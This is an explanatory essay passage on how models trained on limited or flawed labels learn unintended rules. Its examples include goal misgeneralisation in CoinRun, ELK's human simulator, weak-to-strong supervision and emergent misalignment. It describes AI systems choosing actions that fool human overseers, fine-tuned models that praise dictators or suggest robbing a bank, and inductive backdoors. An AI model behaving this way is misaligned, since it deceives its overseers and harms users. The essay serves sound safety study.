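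The effect also occurs in models newer than the networks in those experiments. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of a language model fine-tuned twice with different random seeds, the numbers that fix arbitrary choices such as the order of the training examples. Both versions were 60% accurate, but only 20% of their predictions overlapped. That is the smallest overlap possible, since two models that are each right 60% of the time must both be right in at least 20% of cases. So large a difference is unlikely to be typical, though the same research found significant variation between seeds across standard language tests. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers need stronger evidence before claiming that one model beats another, because two runs of a single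 model can differ by a statistically significant amount.

The company can run the same check with little compute by fine-tuning its classifier five times with different seeds and comparing how the five versions classify messages from the unlabelled pool. If they agree on the held-out messages but disagree on many of the unlabelled ones, the labelled examples don't determine how to classify those messages. Agreement on the unlabelled messages would not show that the classifications are correct, because all five versions might have learned the same shortcut.

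### The agent that ran past the coin

In the tank story, the network's mistake left it performing no better than chance. A system can also remain highly capable but use its abilities for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the standard demonstration. In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward serves the same purpose as labels in supervised learning.

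Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably even though the program-generated levels varied a great deal. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

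The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct. But "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), compared an agent trained this way with a simple program that moved right and jumped at random. With the coin in random places, the trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels and the simple program in 55.50%, so most of the coins the agent collected were probably just in its path.

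Langosco and colleagues checked what the agent had learned by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. If the agent's goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The training method also used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward the agent could expect from its current position. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different wrong goals from the same rewards.

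In another game, the agent had to navigate a maze to a yellow line. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is obviously a mistake, because training never showed whether the colour or the shape mattered. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The substitute goal, collecting keys, did not exactly match the real one even during training.

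A little variety could make a large difference. When the researchers placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough. But in the first team's maze experiments, where the agent was looking for cheese in the upper right corner, it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. No fixed amount of variety seems to be enough in every case.

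### Can anyone predict which goal a system will learn?

If a network's bias decides between rules that fit equally well, knowing the bias in advance would help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 to reach one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

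Training did not require the agents to behave consistently in these tests, but they mostly did. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose the object with the higher score. Their predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent had followed colour. Which feature an agent favours can evidently depend on the network, the objects or other details of training, so a preference found in one system may not hold in another.

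The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. A preference learned in the first stage often survived the second, even when the second goal didn't involve it. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Changing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model that predicted an agent's choices from its training history with good accuracy.

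These results support the critics' claim that learning is far from a random choice among possible rules. They also show that a strong, partly predictable bias may still favour an unintended goal. However, the agents were small image networks, and nobody has shown that the same patterns hold for large language models.

### Shortcuts in language models

Tests on larger models have found the same basic problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models use a sentence's grammatical structure as a clue to its topic, because certain structures appeared with certain topics in their fine-tuning data. Their performance drops when a familiar structure appears with a different topic. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because outsiders can't confirm what data their developers used. The research did not cover models that reason step by step before answering.

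*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images and found that even the best of that time frequently relied on spurious features. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped the models handle spurious patterns they had not seen before, but reduced their overall performance. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

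Written instructions can also leave a model to choose between several readings. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a more recent test of this, in which language models wrote ten programs for each incomplete description of a short programming task. All ten programs behaved identically for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the test. The models had settled on one reading, and often it was not the intended one. So a model can strongly prefer one interpretation, as the critics say, without giving any sign that the instruction was ambiguous.

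*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the experiment closest to the company's situation. The researchers took restaurant reviews labelled positive or negative and kept only the positive ones that mentioned ambiance and the negative ones that didn't. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict that a review was positive whenever it mentioned ambiance. The training set contained 4,038 reviews, more than ten times as many as the company's 400 messages, but none of them contradicted the wrong rule.

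### One spurious feature in the threat classifier

Suppose that the people whose threats the company found also tended to swear, so that every threat in the labelled set contains a swear word and no harmless message does. "Flag messages that express an intention to harm someone" and "flag messages that contain a swear word" then match all 400 labels. They disagree only about kinds of message that the experts never saw:

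| Message | In the labelled set? | Intended rule | Swear-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll break your damn legs" | Yes, this kind | Threat | Threat |
| "You will kill it on stage tonight" | Yes, this kind | No threat | No threat |
| "I know where your sister parks" | No | Threat | No threat |
| "Damn, that was a great show" | No | No threat | Threat |

Both rules get all 100 held-out messages right. If 5% of harmless messages and 80% of threats contain a swear word, the swear-word rule would flag about 500,000 harmless messages in the pool of 10 million. It would also catch about 1,360 of the roughly 1,700 threats. Fewer than three in every thousand flagged messages would be threats.

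The company may have a pretrained model that represents intentions perfectly well and still end up close to the swear-word rule. Suppose a linear classifier uses two of the model's features. The swearing feature is 1 if a message contains a swear word and −1 if not. The harm feature is 0.5 if the message expresses an intention to harm and −0.5 if not. Both weights start at zero:

score = w₁ × swearing + w₂ × harm

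Each step of the fitting loop changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature. Swearing and harm always agree in the labelled messages, so both weights grow together, and w₁ is always twice w₂. When the weights reach 2 and 1, labelled threats score 2.5 and harmless messages score −2.5, giving probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. But the message about the sister's parking place scores −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the classifier passes it as harmless. It flags "Damn, that was a great show", which scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

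If the harm feature were 2 or −2 instead, w₂ would be twice w₁, and a model trained on the same labels would give the right answer for both messages. The result depends on how strongly the model represents each feature, and pretraining set these strengths before the experts labelled anything. A better pretrained model might therefore solve the company's problem, as the critics of Yudkowsky's argument would expect, but the company couldn't tell from its 400 labels whether the problem was solved.

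More labels of the same two kinds wouldn't help either. The company needs messages on which the two rules disagree, and it won't know to look for them unless it suspects that swearing is a problem. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one way to list possible problems of this kind. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns that recur in them. For each pattern, it writes a yes-or-no test that a program can run on any text. The company could run these tests on its 300 training messages and find that the test for swear words matched the experts' labels every time. Other methods look for cases on which rules that fit the examples equally well disagree.

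One or two harmless messages with swear words may not be enough to rule out the swear-word rule, because the company stops training once its model matches 99% of the labels. If the 300 training messages included three of these, the rule would get them wrong and still match the other 297, which is 99%. With six, it would match only 98%, and training would continue.

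## Does the system learn the intended concept or the labeller's habits?

The swear-word rule matched the experts' labels as well as the intended rule did. The labelling process is everything that produced the labels, including the experts' mistakes and the limits of their knowledge. A model that reproduces this process can match the labels even better than one that has learned what a threat is.

Suppose the experts assume that anyone who writes "haha" is joking, so they label every threat containing it, such as "I know where you live haha", as "no threat". This mislabels 15 of the 300 training messages, so a model that correctly identifies every threat will score only 95%. A model that also learns the experts' exception for "haha" will score 100%. The company keeps training until the score reaches 99%, so the model ends up learning the exception.

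Unlike a random mistake, the habit carries over to new messages. Testing on the 100 held-out messages doesn't expose the problem, because the same experts labelled them. If they made the same mistake on five of those messages, the first model again scores 95% and the second 100%. If a fifth of the roughly 1,700 threats in the pool contain "haha", the second model misses about 340 of them, and anyone who notices can get a threat past it by adding "haha".

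### Pointing at a concept the model already has

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes how a system might learn the intended concept even from flawed labels. He writes about human values rather than threats. People's values affect what they do, so a model that predicts the world well enough must contain those values somewhere. That alone isn't much use, because the model may have no simple part that stands for them. A simulation of every molecule in a forest, for example, contains all the information about the trees but has no simple part that stands for "tree".

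Neural networks trained only to predict often have such a part, for example a single neuron or a direction in their activations. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of a thing that keeps only the information that matters far away from it. The exact position of each cell in a trunk, for instance, makes no noticeable difference to someone across a field. A model with limited capacity predicts better if it uses summaries like this, and he thinks it will probably have a simple representation of human values for the same reason.

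If it does, a few labels only need to point to the concept. One reviewer of the post compares this to meeting someone who doesn't speak your language and points at two power outlets. You would assume they meant "power outlets", not "places to avoid touching with a screwdriver", although both descriptions fit.

The labels are only a proxy for what people value, and a system that models the labelling process will predict the labels better than one that relies on its concept of human values. Wentworth's solution requires labels that are good enough for the system to tell that this concept is relevant, but too noisy for it to work out how people produced them. The system would then use its concept of human values to predict the labels, and never discover that modelling the labellers would work better. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of label quality that meets both conditions.

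### How wide is the window?

A rough calculation shows what the window depends on. Suppose the learner chooses the rule that gives the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to state the rule and to correct its mistakes. (Neural networks don't do this exactly, but a preference for simple rules pushes them in that direction.) If the pretrained model has a million concepts, picking one takes about 20 bits. Correcting a rule that is wrong on 5% of the labels takes about 0.286 bits per label, or 86 bits for 300 labels. Without any rule, each label takes 1 bit if about half of them are "threat".

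The experts' habit takes more bits to describe if it is complicated. The table assumes 20 extra bits for a simple habit, like "haha", and 200 for one that varies with the expert's mood and the time of day.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for corrections | Total for 300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 20 | 86 | 106 |
| What the experts call a threat (complicated habit) | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| What the experts call a threat (simple habit) | 40 | 0 | 40 |
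| No rule | 0 | 300 | 300 |

If the experts' habit is complicated, "threat" gives the shortest description for anything between about 28 and 700 labels. With fewer labels, stating a rule takes more bits than it saves, and with more, describing the experts' habit gives a shorter description. If the habit is simple, the range shrinks to between 28 and 70 labels, so the company's 300 are too many for "threat" to be the shortest. If the habit takes fewer than about 8 bits to describe, "threat" is never the shortest, however many labels there are.

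Random labelling mistakes widen the window, as Wentworth suggests. If the experts also mislabelled a random 10% of messages, the window for the simple habit would run from about 48 to 170 labels, because the mistakes would partly hide the habit. None of this helps if the company requires a rule to match 99% of the labels, since that excludes the "threat" rule however short its description is. The title of Steven Byrnes's post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), which links to Wentworth's, refers to a similar pair of risks.

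### Wentworth's estimates and the objections

Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will form a simple representation of human values. If they do, he gives a 10–20% chance that a system trained on people's labels or feedback will use that representation. He puts the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These are his personal estimates and aren't based on any experiment.

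The second estimate is low partly because he expects most training objectives to be so poor that even a little data would distinguish them from human values. People would have to try many objectives and keep the systems that seemed to behave well. He thinks the most likely failure is that this process selects systems that only appear to do what people want.

A commenter argued that a model good enough to have a concept of human values would also have concepts of what various groups of people say about values. If the labels come from what people say, one of these concepts will probably match the labels better than the concept of human values does. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the path to fail. In the calculation above, a model trained on a great deal of human writing might need only a few bits to describe the experts' habits, and in that case the window disappears.

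Others doubted that human values are a natural abstraction. Wentworth later said he was fairly confident that the things people value, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves, which vary more between cultures. One reviewer, who thought 10% was much too high, wrote that "human values" as people use the phrase is a mess of contradictions. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could use ten examples to recognise the values an ideal philosopher might reach after long reflection.

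Even "tree" may have unclear boundaries. Another commenter predicted that networks trained on different data would often classify saplings, logs and plastic Christmas trees differently. A company that labels only typical threats could have the same trouble with borderline ones.

### The human simulator

Labellers can also favour the wrong rule without making any mistakes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, but the people watching see only a diamond.

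The researchers consider training another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple scenarios in which people are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would then get every training question right:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into terms people use.
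- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way no person could detect, the direct translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the human simulator answers "yes". A system that relied on the human simulator's answer would still have an incentive to choose actions that fool people.

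Any labelling mistake favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside, because even without them the two reporters have the same loss and it isn't obvious which one training would find. In terms of the table, neither rule then needs any corrections, so the learner picks the one with the shorter description. More labels of the same kind can't change that choice, because the two reporters disagree only about cases that people can't judge.

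One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it should do badly on this measure. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample: a reporter could imagine several situations that a person would consider consistent with the video, and use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among them. Its answers would then vary with that state without revealing what happened to the diamond. *ELK prize results* considers worst cases, so it doesn't show how often training would produce a human simulator.

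### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this problem at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new cases. They then fine-tuned a much stronger pretrained model, the student, on those flawed labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct labels and called its accuracy the ceiling. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

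share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that merely copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image network that classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. A linear classifier on the features of a stronger model, pretrained without category labels, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy reached with correct labels, a score of about 0.42.

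The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size. Results were worst for reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. This is discouraging for the company's chatbot, because developers use reward models to train assistants.

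The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the correct labels increased the share recovered by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 points compared with stopping according to held-out labels from the supervisor. The company would face the same difficulty if it used held-out messages labelled by the same experts to decide when to stop.

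To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own verdicts:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to labels that are probabilities. The student's own prediction is 1 if the probability it outputs is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers raised α gradually to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

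Suppose the supervisor gives a veiled threat a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. The ordinary loss pulls the student down towards 0.3. Under the confidence loss with α = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss increased the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse, as one would expect if their own predictions were less reliable.

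The researchers set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as positive, which suited their balanced tasks. The company would need a different threshold because far fewer than half of its messages are threats.

For reward modelling, the team first trained the student to predict the words of the chatbot conversations, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This increased the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Flawed labels could also make the correct concept easier to find. On a selection of language tasks, a linear classifier trained on correct labels was 72% accurate with the original model's features and 78% accurate with the features of the model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels. A company might therefore fine-tune a model on many cheap labels to make a concept easier to find, then use a smaller number of careful labels to identify it.

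### Which mistakes does a model copy?

The worked example with "haha" relies on the assumption that a predictable mistake does more damage than a random one. Burns and colleagues tested this by creating sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistake. In one experiment, the supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of a model's features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce every mistake, and it did little better than its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped the same share of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

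In a more extreme test, they made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question. The student then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The confidence loss raised this to only about 5%.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, which seems encouraging for Wentworth's argument. But these students were pretrained to predict human writing, not the errors of small language models like their supervisors. A future model supervised by people may imitate their mistakes much more easily, and Burns and colleagues list this as a reason their results may be too optimistic. The students had probably also seen similar tasks in pretraining, often with good human answers, which may have made the right concept easier to bring out than it would be for a task beyond human ability.

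Later research has tried to explain when a student surpasses its supervisor. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, distinguish easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. Suppose the supervisor recognises violent words but not veiled menace. It can correctly label "I know where your sister parks, and I'll kill her" as a threat because the message contains "kill". A student trained on enough messages like this can learn that the first half is threatening too, and then flag "I know where your sister parks" when it appears alone.

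Messages that contain only the hard pattern are of little use for training because the supervisor's labels for them are unreliable. In a simulation, students trained with very few overlapping cases performed poorly on the hard pattern and sometimes even on the easy one. Their accuracy approached that of a model trained on correct labels as the share of overlapping cases grew. Shin and colleagues also report that overlap correlated with students' success on real datasets.

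A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the main limits come from the supervisor and the training objective, and warns that too much training makes the student overfit the supervisor's labels. Both accounts suggest that the company should consider which messages the experts label correctly and how closely the model has to match their labels, as well as the labels' overall accuracy.

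### Labels from the model itself

If the concept is already in the model, people might not need to label anything. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training data and then fine-tuned them on the result. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels *D* with a high score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

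P(D) measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels, so a set that follows one familiar concept scores well. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. Without this second term, the model could sometimes get a high score by giving every case the same label. α sets the balance between the two terms.

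The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the program picks a case, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. It can also return to a case and change its label, so a poor start caused only a moderate loss of accuracy.

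The table compares models fine-tuned on labels from outside with models fine-tuned on these self-generated labels.

| Task | Source of outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with self-generated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
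| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? | One person per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The last task is the clearest case of a model doing better than human labels would have allowed. Guessing would get half of the pairs right, and the recruited labellers got only 60% of the test pairs and about 54% of the training pairs right. The chatbot result is harder to interpret because the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. The model may have avoided the quirks of individual labellers but kept any habits that most of them share.

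Wen and colleagues also found that self-generated labels worked much better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. They suspect that even the wrong self-generated labels fit the model's understanding of the task. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, random mistakes had been among the least harmful. The damage from a mistake therefore seems to depend both on whether it is predictable and on how it relates to the concepts the model already has.

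*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It argues that fitting labels exactly leads to overfitting, because a language model can represent so many rules, and that engineers should favour coherent behaviour, meaning behaviour that is jointly likely according to the pretrained model. The most coherent behaviour also has the shortest description given that model, so favouring coherence is the same preference that produced the window for labels. But coherence may not rule out a human simulator, since labels for "what most people would call a threat" could be just as coherent as labels for "threat".

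The method fails when the model has no strong concept of what the person wants. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has little to do with a pretrained model's concept of a good poem.

The team also used the method on a larger scale. A pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so they measure agreement with that model rather than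 directly with people.

People still specified the goal in this experiment with the words "helpful, harmless, and honest". Wen and colleagues say people would also need to check whether a model interprets such words as intended. If the messaging company doesn't want to flag "I'll sue you", but the model's concept of a threat includes it, the model's labels will be coherent but wrong about every such message until someone corrects it.

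## What else changes when a model is trained on a narrow set of examples?

The company's threat classifier outputs a single number, so anything it learns wrongly can only lead to a wrong verdict. A chatbot writes replies on any subject a customer raises, and fine-tuning it on one subject can change its answers on others. For example, fine-tuning GPT-3 on Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers gave it some odd new associations about gender and religion. Later experiments produced much larger changes, often from examples with no obvious connection to the changed behaviour.

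### Insecure code and praise for dictators

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is probably the better guide to how often the problem occurs, because those questions weren't chosen based on the model's answers.

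As a control, the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. A model fine-tuned on this version showed little of the broad misalignment, even though the text was almost identical. The flawed code can't have caused the misalignment alone, because the apparent reason for writing it also mattered.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning on any of the incorrect sets made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. One model, fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank and starting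 a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the data.

The company could run into this problem if it has too few real threats to improve its classifier and fine-tunes a language model to write realistic ones. That model might become hostile in other conversations too. Judging by the security-course control, the company could reduce the risk by having each training request explain that the messages will help to train a filter. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on this technique, called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour. It reduced emergent misalignment, perhaps because a model asked for a bad answer is already likely to give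 one, so training changes the model less.

### Old bird names and German cities

Harmless examples can have similar effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, they used a list that paired numbers with cities. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a replication in which the model learned, for example, to answer "Danzig", the old German name for Gdańsk, when asked for a place related to the number 91. The training data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to express German nationalism unprompted and talk about the imperial and Nazi eras.

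These cases show the same problem as the swear-word rule. "Give the nineteenth-century name when someone asks about a bird" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would" both match every example about birds. Testing the model on held-out questions about other birds wouldn't distinguish the two rules either. The company would have to ask the model about something else, such as the latest inventions, and it would have little reason to think of that.

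*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from a commercial model. Anthropic reported that a dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 had made it more dishonest, which the company discovered only after releasing the model. The effects of narrow training don't always spread, however. For example, training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

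### Which character would write these examples?

The leading explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to represent many kinds of author and character, and how each writes, because it has to predict text by millions of different people. Training it as an assistant makes one kind of character much more likely than the others, and further fine-tuning acts as evidence about that character. An assistant that keeps slipping security flaws into people's code is more likely to be malicious than one that doesn't, and a malicious character would also give bad answers about money and politics. Researchers at Anthropic call a general version of this idea the persona selection model.

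Bayes' rule gives the idea a precise form:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(example₁ | character) × … × P(exampleₙ | character)

Suppose there are only two possible characters, a helpful one with a starting probability of 99.9% and a malicious one with 0.1%. Suppose also that the malicious character is twice as likely as the helpful one to write each piece of flawed code. Each example then doubles the odds in favour of malice. After ten examples the odds have risen by a factor of 1,024, and the malicious character has a probability of about 51%. After 20 examples it has 99.9%. If the user has asked for flawed code for a course, both characters are equally likely to provide it, so the odds stay where they began. (Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, and real fine-tuning on insecure code needs far more than 20 examples. The point is that evidence about a character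 can add up quickly, and that a stated purpose can cancel it.)

Wang and colleagues found two results that fit this account. When they repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect can't just be damage to safety training. They also used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, rewarding incorrect answers. A reward is a single number per answer and contains far less information than a written example, but this training also produced misalignment in many cases. That would be easier to understand if the model already contained a harmful character and training only had to make it more prominent. The written reasoning of some of these models included mentions of a "bad boy persona".

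### Looking for the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character directly using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They ran GPT-4o on the same test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active. They then steered the model with each feature, adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model wrote, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

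The strongest feature was one the team named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Among the models the team compared, the change in this feature alone was enough to distinguish the misaligned ones from the rest. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

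Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. By steering single features, they could make as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the likely origins of these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

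Steering shows that these features can cause the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning works by treating the examples as evidence about their author. Nadaf contrasts this inference account with an accumulation account, in which training changes whatever internal directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour.

Nadaf had the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so it accounted for the difference in the model's activations. These differences followed much the same set of directions across four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine, and the directions existed before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, the share of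 misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also did more harm than their combined separate effects would suggest. This fits the inference account, because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one.

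In the same paper, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the model may need them to learn to give bad advice at all, and not only for the behaviour to spread beyond that task. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the security-course result in the model's answers. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models fine-tuned on the security-course version. The expected difference appeared only in a much finer measurement, the direction in which the first training step moved the model. By that measure, a step on harmless chat moved the model further towards misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did. All these results come from one fairly small model, and stating a purpose may have a stronger effect in larger ones.

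### Does a single character explain everything?

Hunter and colleagues tested the explanation on 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and power seeking. They strengthened one trait at a time in three models and measured how the other 23 changed. Their methods included ordinary fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, reinforcement learning, and a written instruction to show the trait. Across all the methods, the average side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended effect.

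If training simply selected a character who has the trait, it should matter little how the trait was taught. But it mattered a good deal. Fine-tuning different models on the same trait had similar side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.71, while the correlation between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning was only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues conclude that this counts against a strong version of the persona selection model. (They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the differences may be noise.)

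The side effects did not always resemble a plausible person. Demonstrations of cooperation made the models less agreeable, more inclined to punish and more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would lead us to expect. Predictions based on how traits go together in people had a correlation of only about 0.32 with the actual side effects. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, also drifted back towards its pretrained version whichever trait the researchers trained. Some side effects may therefore come from partly undoing the training that made the model an assistant, rather than from the model taking on a new character.

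*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it will account for all of the trained model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues list two rival explanations: such effects could be ordinary learning from the data, or they could follow from the geometry of the model's activations. They also mention experiments in which one model passes a trait to another using only sequences of numbers. It is hard to see what a reader could infer about an author from those, so inferred character is unlikely to explain every case.

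### Can anyone predict the side effects?

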